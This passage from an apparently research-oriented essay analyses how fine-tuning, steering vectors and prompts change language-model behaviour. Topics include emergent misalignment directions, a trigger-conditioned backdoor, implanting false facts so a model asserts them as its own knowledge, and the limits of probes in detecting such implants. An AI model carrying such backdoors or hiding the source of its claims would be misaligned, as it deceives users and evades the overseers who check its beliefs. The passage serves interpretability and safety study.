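| Task | What the model learned to do | What the test asked |
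|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Always pick the riskier (or always the safer) of two unlabelled options | Whether the model is risky or cautious |
| Locations | Give distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities | Which city it is, and facts about it |
| Functions | Predict the output of a Python function with a six-letter codename | What the function does |
| Backdoor | Pick the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger, and the safe one otherwise | Whether the model has a backdoor |

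The adapters changed only MLP matrices, either in every layer or in just one. They had rank 64, so an adapter on a single matrix could have added vectors in up to 64 independent directions, depending on the text. To see how many directions the single-layer adapters used, the researchers recorded the vectors these adapters added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. In the first three tasks, nearly every pair of added vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so each of these adapters was in effect using a single direction, even in the passage about Nelson.

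The researchers then tested whether a fixed vector could replace the adapter. They averaged the vectors the adapter had added and steered the original model with that average. For one function, 3x + 2, this worked in early layers, though less consistently than the adapter. Vectors they trained from scratch did better, and matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that its later layers use them in many tasks. If so, training can produce safe choices just by moving the activations towards "caution", which also changes how the model describes itself. When they converted the direction for safe behaviour into words, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Japanese words for reduction. Training on texts that condemn Pryke might likewise move the activations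 towards an existing representation of badness, making the model harsher about anyone.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to rank-one adapters in a single layer. In one task, a model learned to write insecure code and then had to describe the code it writes. With the adapter, 85 per cent of its answers showed awareness of the trained behaviour, compared with 87 per cent for a vector trained from scratch and 76 per cent for one extracted from the adapter. But the vectors for insecure code were almost perpendicular to those for risky choices, and swapping one for the other produced the right self-description only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. So even if training on Pryke left a constant vector, it might not be a vector for negativity in general.

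Some results fit the account less well. The vector for Tokyo in the locations task didn't convert into any intelligible words. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the trained vectors for the functions by subtracting the activations at a codename from those at the function's ordinary name. The trained vectors had little similarity to these predictions. They also had little similarity to each other when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Quite different vectors can therefore have the same effect on behaviour. So a probe for valence might detect nothing unusual at Pryke's name, even though the vector there leads later layers to treat him as bad.

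*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes another possible exception. A rank-one adapter recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning problems. Steering with the adapter's directions was inconclusive, because they had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the size of normal activations. Perhaps the adapter has to act at some tokens and not at others, which a constant vector can't do.

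### How constant is it?

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A rank-one adapter adds b(a·h), which lies along b for any incoming vector h. Its additions at any two tokens therefore have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1, even if the addition is a thousand times larger at Pryke's name than at Nelson's. So the measurements by Wang and colleagues show that a rank-64 adapter behaved like a rank-one adapter, but not that it added the same amount everywhere. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly describes adapters of any rank as conditional steering, in which a·h controls the strength and b the direction.

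The success of a fixed vector is better evidence of constancy, but the tasks differ in where the vector was added. For risky and safe behaviour, the researchers added the trained vector at the last token before the answer in every prompt. For locations and functions, they also used a fixed vector but added it only at the tokens of a codename, such as "City 12345", so it had no effect unless the codename was in the prompt. In these two tasks, the researchers had in effect supplied a key. The results are relevant to keyed association because they show that one vector, added at an invented name, can give a model usable information about the thing it names.

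The most surprising result came from the backdoor task, where the researchers added the same vector to the final token of every prompt, yet the model chose the risky option only when the trigger was present. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The vector probably changed the final token's query to match the keys at the trigger, so that attention brought in information favouring risk only in prompts with the trigger. When the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, the backdoor stopped working.

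A constant change to the activations can therefore produce conditional behaviour. A vector added at the end of every prompt could make the model attend to Pryke's name wherever it occurs and condemn only him. However, the model couldn't report that it had a backdoor. With either the adapter or the vector, it did worse on that test than the untrained model, so the task doesn't show whether a vector can produce the wider generalisation seen in the other tasks.

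Researchers can also train a change that takes effect only when the prompt contains a particular token. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, added the invented word "~kidmode" to the vocabulary of Mistral 7B. They trained only the word's initial vector, which has 4,096 numbers, until asking for "a ~kidmode answer" produced answers suitable for children. On a ten-point scale of child-friendliness, this closed 69 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. An adapter with 3.4 million parameters closed 60 per cent, but it affected every prompt. The comparison is limited because the fine-tuned models often repeated themselves and the researchers hadn't looked for the best training settings.

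In one of their examples, the model also wrote a more technical answer when the user asked for "a not ~kidmode answer". It seems to have combined the new word with "not", whereas the factual edits that Liu and colleagues tested failed to combine in this way. If training changed only the initial vectors for Pryke's name, the judgement could be just as flexible, but it would be tied to the spelling of the name.

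### Keyed and constant changes in numbers

A small calculation shows how measurements could separate the two kinds of change. Let h be the vector that enters the adapted layer at a person's name, and let k be the vector for Pryke, both scaled to length 1. A rank-one change keyed to Pryke adds b(k·h). For vectors of length 1, k·h is their cosine similarity, which I write below as s. If b has a projection of −3 on the valence direction v, the change in valence is

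v·b(k·h) = −3s

Pryke's vector has s = 1, so his valence changes by −3. A rival ferry owner whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with Pryke's gets a change of −3 × 0.9 = −2.7, and the dentist, at 0.2, gets −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. A constant vector c doesn't depend on h, so if v·c = −3, the change is −3 for all three.

Training might also leave a mixture, in which case

change = α + βs

where α is the constant part and β the keyed part. The last column of the table uses α = −1 and β = −2.

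| Name | Similarity to Pryke | Keyed | Constant | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunstan Pryke | 1.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Rival ferry owner | 0.9 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| Dentist | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Someone with nothing in common | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An experimenter could plot the change in valence against similarity for a few hundred names. A constant vector would give a flat line, and a keyed change would give a sloping line through the origin. A mixture would give a sloping line that misses the origin, with the slope measuring the keyed part and the intercept measuring the constant part. In the last column, the slope between the ferry owner and the dentist is (−2.8 + 1.4) / (0.9 − 0.2) = −2, and the intercept is −1.

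A spread that weakens as similarity falls is therefore evidence for keying, because a constant vector would change the ferry owner and the dentist by the same amount. A flat line is harder to interpret, because keying can produce one too. In the earlier example of names with a shared part, any two names had a cosine similarity of one half, so a change keyed to Pryke gave everyone else half of his verdict. A plot of those other people would show a cluster at −1.5, which the experimenter might mistake for the effect of a constant vector. Including words that aren't names, such as "harbour", would help distinguish the two, since a constant vector would change those words as well.

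The measurements should come from directly after the adapted layer, because later layers can make an even shift uneven. The reason two vectors are similar also matters. If the rival ferry owner's vector resembles Pryke's because he falsified records too, a model that constructs its judgements could produce the same slope. The experimenter would need some people whose names resemble Pryke's but whose conduct doesn't, and others whose conduct resembles his but whose names don't.

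### Directions for misalignment and persona

No one seems to have made such a plot for a trained judgement of a person, but research on emergent misalignment comes fairly close. Early results seemed to support a single direction. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed a difference of means from the activations of misaligned models and used it to increase or reduce misbehaviour. Models trained on different datasets had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

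In the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues took another approach, using what they called persona vectors. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes it, they compared a model's activations when prompted to show a trait, such as being evil, with its activations when prompted to suppress it. The resulting vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change the model's personality, and steering along them could control the change. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that these vectors give access to behaviour that the weights already contain. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues calculated the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. In several model families, they found that adding this difference to the original model's activations also made that model broadly misaligned.

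Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the relevant directions exist before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He did this in four subject areas, including medicine and code, and found a small set of directions for each. The four sets overlapped far more than random ones would.

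When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the training used something already in the model. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so they may have been necessary for learning anything from those data. The study covers only one model.

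Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that misaligned models share a general direction. They point out that the datasets behind that claim all consist of examples of people asking for advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 across layers, but the medical direction had a similarity of only −0.04 with one from insecure code. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical data as code with the same content produced a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the original medical direction.

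They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. If both models had become misaligned by moving the same way along one line, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

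Li and colleagues then looked at how misbehaviour spreads. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that allow a harmful answer and measured how far each one lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After the harmful training, GPT-5.4 scored the model's answers for evilness. The scores fell as distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is the graded pattern that a keyed change should produce, although it concerns whole prompts rather than names.

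The result is more persuasive because a general instruction to be evil didn't produce the same consistent decline. On a different set of prompts, four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and varied widely between models.

These correlations warrant caution. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts before correlating them, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer that gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and such prompts may leave more room for evil answers. Distance hardly predicted how the scores changed when the researchers paraphrased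 a question or added random tokens to it.

A rank correlation also can't show how large the constant part is. Scores that fall from 60 to 55 and scores that fall from 60 to 0 can both have a correlation of −1. In the calculation above, the finding shows that β isn't zero but doesn't give a value for α. The result is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found, since an adapter can add one direction in different amounts.

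*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the phenomenon is. Narrow training did produce misalignment in its experiments, and a few good examples at first seemed enough to reverse it, but much of that quick recovery depended on the length of the training answers. Internal measures, such as how similar the adapter's weights were at different stages, didn't reliably change when the behaviour did.

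Even a stable misalignment direction would describe the character the model adopts, so researchers would have to look separately for a direction that represents the model's judgements of other people.

### Traces on unrelated text

If training adds a constant vector, that vector should be present even when the model processes text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave bad advice, played a word-guessing game or had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

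They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

A change tied to particular names or topics should contribute little to δ, because random texts seldom mention them, whereas averaging would preserve a constant vector. So δ is an estimate of the constant part in the calculation above.

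The vector δ contained much information about the training. When the researchers converted it into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned models, and the model trained to favour cats wrote about a "cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A second language model was given these results and allowed to ask the fine-tuned models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 questions but not the results.

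To find out what this vector does, Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along δ with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers conclude that the constant part is a kind of overfitting. If all the training texts are about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time.

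Mixing ordinary web text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. Even one web text for every ten documents had a clear effect. With equal numbers of each, the second language model could no longer infer much about the training. The false facts also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in the other two models. Those two seem to have kept most of what they had learned about topics such as baking temperatures after losing most of the constant vector. This suggests that the facts didn't depend on that vector, as expected if the models retrieve them only when the topic comes up.

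Later methods give partly similar results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that turns differences in activations into sentences. The system identified the secret word for most of the models that played the guessing game, but did worse than Minder and colleagues' method on emergent misalignment. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the earlier method needs a very strong signal, and instead compares the two models' scores for possible next words.

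Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training, which uses varied data. The constant vectors in many experiments might therefore result from unusually narrow training sets. A model trained only on texts that condemn Pryke would probably have a large δ, but δ might represent ferries or the style of an angry newspaper column rather than a judgement. The experimenter would have to project δ onto a valence direction v and compare v·δ with the value for a model trained on neutral texts about Pryke.

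### The place of the adapter and the place of the judgement

One can't find a judgement by looking at which weights the training changed, because training had broad effects whether the adapters were in MLP layers, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, or in attention, as in Wu and colleagues' study of first-person reactions.

An MLP layer's input depends partly on attention, so a change in attention can alter what an unchanged MLP retrieves. Suppose the original model has a neuron that responds to fraudsters by adding a value with a valence of −3. At Pryke's name, the match between the incoming vector and the neuron's key is −0.4, and because this is negative, the neuron adds nothing. If training changes only an attention matrix, and this raises the match by 1.4 to 1.0, the neuron adds −3.

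The negative valence now comes from an MLP whose weights haven't changed. The adapter has only connected Pryke to it. This connection can be specific to him because each token can attend to itself, which lets the attention adapter respond to his name. Conversely, a vector added in an MLP layer can work by changing what later attention layers attend to, as the backdoor task shows.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) gives a practical example of an adapter in one place reproducing a change in another. The experimenters wanted a reasoning model to stop thinking sooner, which steering at layer 18 could do. They trained an adapter on only the attention matrices in layers 0 to 18 until it produced the same layer-18 vector as steering. The later layers were unchanged but responded to the new vector.

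Researchers can find the components that carry a trained effect without knowing which weights are responsible. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with adapters in both attention and MLP layers. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

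They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The effect was large in the financial and sports models, though the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The heads clearly matter, but a head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and adapters in earlier layers had changed that input. The heads might just pass on something an earlier MLP had added. Haseeb and Tahir also ranked only attention heads, so their search couldn't have picked out an MLP.

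For a judgement of Pryke, an experimenter could separate the two possibilities. Let g₀ be a component with its original weights and g₁ the same component after training, and let h₀ and h₁ be its inputs before and after training. The change in the valence it adds at Pryke's name is the sum of two parts:

v·[g₁(h₁) − g₀(h₀)] = v·[g₁(h₁) − g₀(h₁)] + v·[g₀(h₁) − g₀(h₀)]

The first part comes from the component's new weights and the second from its new input. For the MLP in the example, the first part is 0 and the second is −3. The experimenter would look in earlier layers for what changed the input. If it was an attention head that adds "fraudster" at Pryke's name, the training would have taught the model a description of him, and the original weights would have produced the judgement.

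## How do stored facts compete with what the prompt says?

A prompt can contradict information stored in a model's weights. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can recall "Warsaw" from its weights or copy "London" from the prompt. Users want the model to follow the prompt when they supply newer information, but to rely on its weights when search results in the prompt contain a false claim.

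Researchers can study this kind of conflict closely because the answer fills a single blank, only two words are serious candidates, and the prompt directly contradicts the stored answer. They can compare the scores of "Warsaw" and "London" at each stage and see which components raise one score relative to the other. Few judgements of a person can be reduced to a choice between two words.

### Attention heads that favour one answer

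In an early study, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, which they gave to GPT-2 models and to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The answer contained either the real capital or the false one at least 80 per cent of the time.

Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often it mentions each place. The more often the text mentions a country, the more often the models gave the real capital. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt if it was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, than if it was an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models relied more on memory, and this reliance appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries.

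The researchers then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer. If one leaves out a rescaling step, a head with output o adds this much to the difference between the two scores:

(u₁ − u₂)·o

Here u₁ and u₂ are the vectors the model uses to score "Warsaw" and "London". A positive result favours the memorised answer, and a negative one favours the answer in the prompt.

From the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, the researchers picked one "memory head" and one "in-context head" and multiplied each head's contribution by various numbers. Multiplying the memory head's contribution by −0.7 had the largest effect. Across all the prompts, it raised answers with the false city from 26 to 86.2 per cent and reduced answers with the real capital from 43 to 4 per cent. Making the model rely on its memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of real capitals only to 50 per cent,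 perhaps because the MLP layers also contribute to recall.

As with the entity cells, a negative multiplier exaggerates how much the model normally depends on the head. The head also seems to specialise in places. Its weights mostly promote geographical words, and the same intervention failed on a broader set of facts, where it made both the memorised answer and the prompt's answer rarer. The head is therefore unlikely to control a general preference for memorised answers.

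*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used that broader range of facts. Its 10,000 prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96 per cent of cases. The scores for both answers rose mostly in the later layers, and attention contributed more than the MLPs to the gap between the two scores.

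Two attention heads supplied about 70 per cent of the contributions that favoured the real answer. They attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple". So when the model gave the stored fact, it was largely because these heads had suppressed the answer in the prompt.

In these two heads, the researchers quintupled the attention from the end of the prompt to the false answer. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, but the share of prompts in which the real answer won rose from 4 to 50 per cent. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent.

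### How well do these results generalise?

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and got largely the same results in both models. But they also found that the results depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. Many product names contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model can copy it from the name without recalling anything. When the researchers repeated the attention change topic by topic, the real answer won most of the time in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. The change is therefore weaker evidence about stored facts than the overall figure of 50 per cent suggests.

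The prompt's repeated wording also affects the answer. The researchers kept only the prompts that GPT-2 small could answer correctly without the false statement. With the false statement included, it gave the correct answer to only 5 per cent of them. When the researchers replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", it gave the correct answer 49.8 per cent of the time. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that GPT-2 often answered "Google" because it was repeating the earlier sentence, rather than because it was treating the claim as true.

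The question format is also a good test of whether the two heads recall facts or only suppress competing answers. Increasing their attention to the false answer reduced the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but real answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In about 1,400 cases, the model now gave neither answer. Suppressing "Google" makes the model answer "Apple" only if "Apple" is already the next most likely word.

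In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no comparable set of specialised heads. Switching off the head that most favoured the prompt's answer, or amplifying the two that most favoured the stored one, raised the share of real answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Llama may spread the work over more heads, or the method of reading scores from intermediate layers may be unreliable in that model. Either way, it would be unsafe to assume that current models settle such conflicts in two or three heads.

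### A direction for relying on the prompt

Another approach is to look for what controls which source the model uses, regardless of the fact in question. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) does this with pairs of prompts that contain the same false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and the same question. One prompt includes an instruction to answer from the statement and the other an instruction to answer from prior knowledge, so the right answers are "London" and "Paris". Because the facts are the same in both, a consistent difference in the activations should reflect which source the model is using rather than the particular city.

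The researchers fine-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on this task. In one layer of each, they found a single direction that controls the choice. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, they could set its value to c and leave the rest of the activation h unchanged:

h ← h − (u·h)u + cu

The model answers from the prompt at one value of c and from memory at another. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably relied on something already in the models.

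This direction works like a general tendency to rely on the prompt and doesn't represent Paris or London, while the facts can still be specific to each country. A model that answers "London" may therefore still store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, since changing c can bring that answer back. But the prompts in this experiment specified which source to use. Most prompts don't, and in those cases the answer may depend more on how strongly the model associates the entity with the stored answer.

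### Measuring how far a prompt changes the answer

One can measure that strength from a model's answers alone. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a persuasion score for a piece of context and a susceptibility score for a question about an entity. If q is the question, c a context and a a possible answer, the persuasion score is

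ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log₂ [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where p(a | c, q) is the probability of the answer after that context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if this context leads to the same probabilities as the average one, and it grows as they diverge. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score, with each context weighted by its probability:

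χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

This is the mutual information between the context and the answer, which measures how much you learn about the answer from knowing which context the model saw.

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, one of which gives a country's capital as London and the other as Oslo. For Poland, the model answers "Warsaw" with probability 0.9 whichever context it sees, and names the city in the context with probability 0.1. Averaged over both contexts, "London" and "Oslo" have a probability of 0.05 each. Either context therefore has a persuasion score of

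0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.9) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.1

The model has no stored fact about an invented country, so it always repeats the city in the context. "London" and "Oslo" then each have an average probability of 0.5, and each context scores log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1. The susceptibility is 0.1 bits for Poland and 1 bit for the invented country.

Du and colleagues found that the prompt tended to sway models' answers less on questions about familiar entities than on questions about unfamiliar ones. This agrees with the results for capitals, where models were more likely to keep the real answer for countries that their training text mentioned often.

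Both scores measure change in any direction. A context that made the model answer "Moscow" instead of "London" could have a high persuasion score, even though the answer didn't match the statement in the context. Susceptibility also depends on the chosen contexts and on the wording of the question, as GPT-2's different responses to a repeated sentence and a question suggest. A low score could mean either that the model has a strong memory of Poland or that prompts in general have little effect on its answers. Separating these explanations would require comparing entities using the same set of contexts.

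### How deeply can training implant a fact?

When researchers implant a false fact by fine-tuning, it may have to compete with both the prompt and the original fact. Slocum and colleagues tested this with the 24 false facts described earlier. They define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and assess the fact's generality, robustness and internal representation.

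Generality means the model uses the fact even when nobody asks about it directly. The false baking temperature of 450 °F, for example, should affect how the model describes safety rules in a commercial kitchen and estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Besides weight edits and document training, the researchers tried system prompts, instructions that come before the user's message. For each fact, they had another model write 20 system prompts and used the most effective one. Prompting and document training both worked well, except on the most implausible facts.

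The researchers tested whether models would keep an implanted fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, whereas models trained on documents kept most facts and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

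More reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false facts either. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it use up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its answer. The model switched between the false fact and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example it acknowledged that recipes commonly recommend 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F. Training had evidently not erased the original fact, but the model still favoured the new one.

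Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on models' internal representations to separate true statements from false ones, using 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original as false, whether the fact was implanted by prompting or by document training. So this kind of probe can't show whether a fact comes from the prompt or the weights. It also doesn't predict whether the model will keep the fact under pressure, since prompted models often abandoned it.

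In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate them, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the fact. The invented documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

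### Which facts resist?

Plausibility made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts into events after the training data ends, plausible but false earlier events, subtle technical errors, and claims that contradict basic knowledge. Nothing stored in the weights directly contradicts an event in the first group, but a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law conflicts with much of what the model has learned about physics. After training on that claim, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

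The original model's probabilities predicted fairly well which facts would take hold. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and measured the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

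Attributing the documents' claims to well-known institutions instead of fictional ones made no clear difference. When every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the notice weakened only the most implausible facts. The researchers also trained on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the fact was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer treated the fact as true. Repeating a claim in training therefore doesn't always implant it, and the effect can depend on whether the model learns to assert the claim as itself or while playing a role.

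Training on varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, also made the model much more likely to use the fact in indirect tasks, although paraphrases of a single description were enough for it to answer direct questions. The size of the weight change was less important, since even a rank-one adapter could implant the facts well if the researchers trained it on the documents ten times instead of once.

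All of these were factual claims, and Slocum and colleagues say that researchers may also need to implant normative beliefs, which they didn't test.

### When a prompt works like memory

A fact in a prompt can sometimes behave much like one stored in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a marked field of its system prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example put a fact in the field and followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true. The training set included about ten thousand false facts and some true ones, so that the field wouldn't mark a statement as false.

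They then put new false facts in the field. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if it relied on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The same generator produced the training and test facts, and the rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

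Despite its low score, the original model sometimes went along with the statements, but when it did, it almost always said where they came from. Much of the training's effect was therefore on whether the model presented a claim as its own knowledge. This change was general, since the weights stored none of the new facts.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the trained model still represented the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to output, and measured how strongly it picked up words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, this signal was much stronger when the field contained a false fact than when it contained none. In the trained model, the signal was about as weak for a false fact in the field as for a true one. False statements elsewhere in the system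 prompt still produced some signal, so the field itself had come to determine how the model treated its contents.

The lens matters here because the belief rate depends on what the model mentions. In a further stage of training, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, which raised the belief rate on several tests. But they acknowledge that a higher rate may not mean the model accepted the facts more deeply, because this stage trained it directly on the behaviour that the belief rate measures.

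Facts in the field were still weaker than facts that Sutradhar and Roger implanted by training a separate model on documents about each one. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up facts in the field more often than the separately trained models gave up theirs. It also did less well with events that happened after its original training data ended, and tended to attribute them to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had found such events among the easiest facts to implant through documents. A fact is therefore easier to write into the weights when the model has stored nothing that conflicts with it, but the model won't necessarily treat the same fact in a prompt as something it already knew.

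## Does a stored judgement yield to evidence as a fact does?

If a prompt says that London is the capital of Poland, this conflicts with the model's stored answer, Warsaw, and only one of the two can be right. Evidence about a person seldom contradicts a stored judgement so directly. Suppose a model has learned that Dunstan Pryke falsified safety records and is a bad man. A prompt then adds that after a fatal accident he sold his house and gave the money to the families of those who drowned. This is consistent with both the falsified records and the judgement, because a bad man can do a generous thing, and he may do it on his lawyer's advice.

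Revising the answer about the capital mainly requires deciding whether the prompt is reliable. Revising the verdict on Pryke also requires deciding what the gift shows about him and how far that offsets what he did. People who accept the same facts can disagree about both, so an experimenter can't mark the new verdict right or wrong, but can check whether the same passage has the same effect on verdicts about different people.

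Bayes' rule offers a rough way to measure that effect. If one treats "Pryke is bad" as a claim with a probability, then

log odds after = log odds before + log [P(gift | bad) / P(gift | not bad)]

Suppose a decent man would be four times as likely as a bad one to make such a gift. A model that puts the probability that Pryke is bad at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, should move to odds of 9 to 4, which is 69 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent should move to 20 per cent. The first model's verdict stays negative and the second's becomes positive, although both gave the passage the same weight. So a verdict may survive the evidence only because it started from a high probability.

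### What each account predicts

The experiment proposed earlier would train a model on the same deeds for Pryke and Leonard Haske, but on a verdict only for Pryke. The experimenter could then give the model the passage about the house with each man's name in it, and a similar passage about a dentist who repaid patients after a mistake. No published study seems to have done this with a trained judgement, so these predictions are inferences from the three accounts.

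| | Keyed association | General disposition | Constructed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Softens for both men, but stays harsher on Pryke | Equally harsh on both men | Softens equally for both men |
| Reasons | Vague remarks about Pryke's character, or reasons found to fit the verdict | A suspicious reading of the gift, whoever made it | The falsified records weighed against the gift |
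| The dentist | Gets full credit for repaying his patients | Gets less credit than before training | Gets full credit for repaying his patients |

A passage that denies the deed would distinguish the accounts more clearly. Suppose the prompt says an inquiry found that a deputy had altered the records without Pryke's knowledge. If the model believes this and constructs its judgements from what it believes, its judgement of Pryke should lose most of its basis. A judgement keyed to Pryke could survive, so the model might accept that he did nothing wrong and still write him a cold reference.

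The row about reasons is the least certain. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents about a false fact, the models defended it by citing supporting details from those documents. A model that had learned only that Pryke is bad would have no such details and would have to find its reasons elsewhere. There is evidence that models can do this.

### Pushing a verdict and getting reasons to match

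Lu and colleagues tested what happens to a model's reasoning when they push its activations along their judgement axis, the line of greatest variation in its answers about contested issues. They added the axis, multiplied by a strength between −1 and 1, to the activations in one layer, and had the model write out its reasoning before answering.

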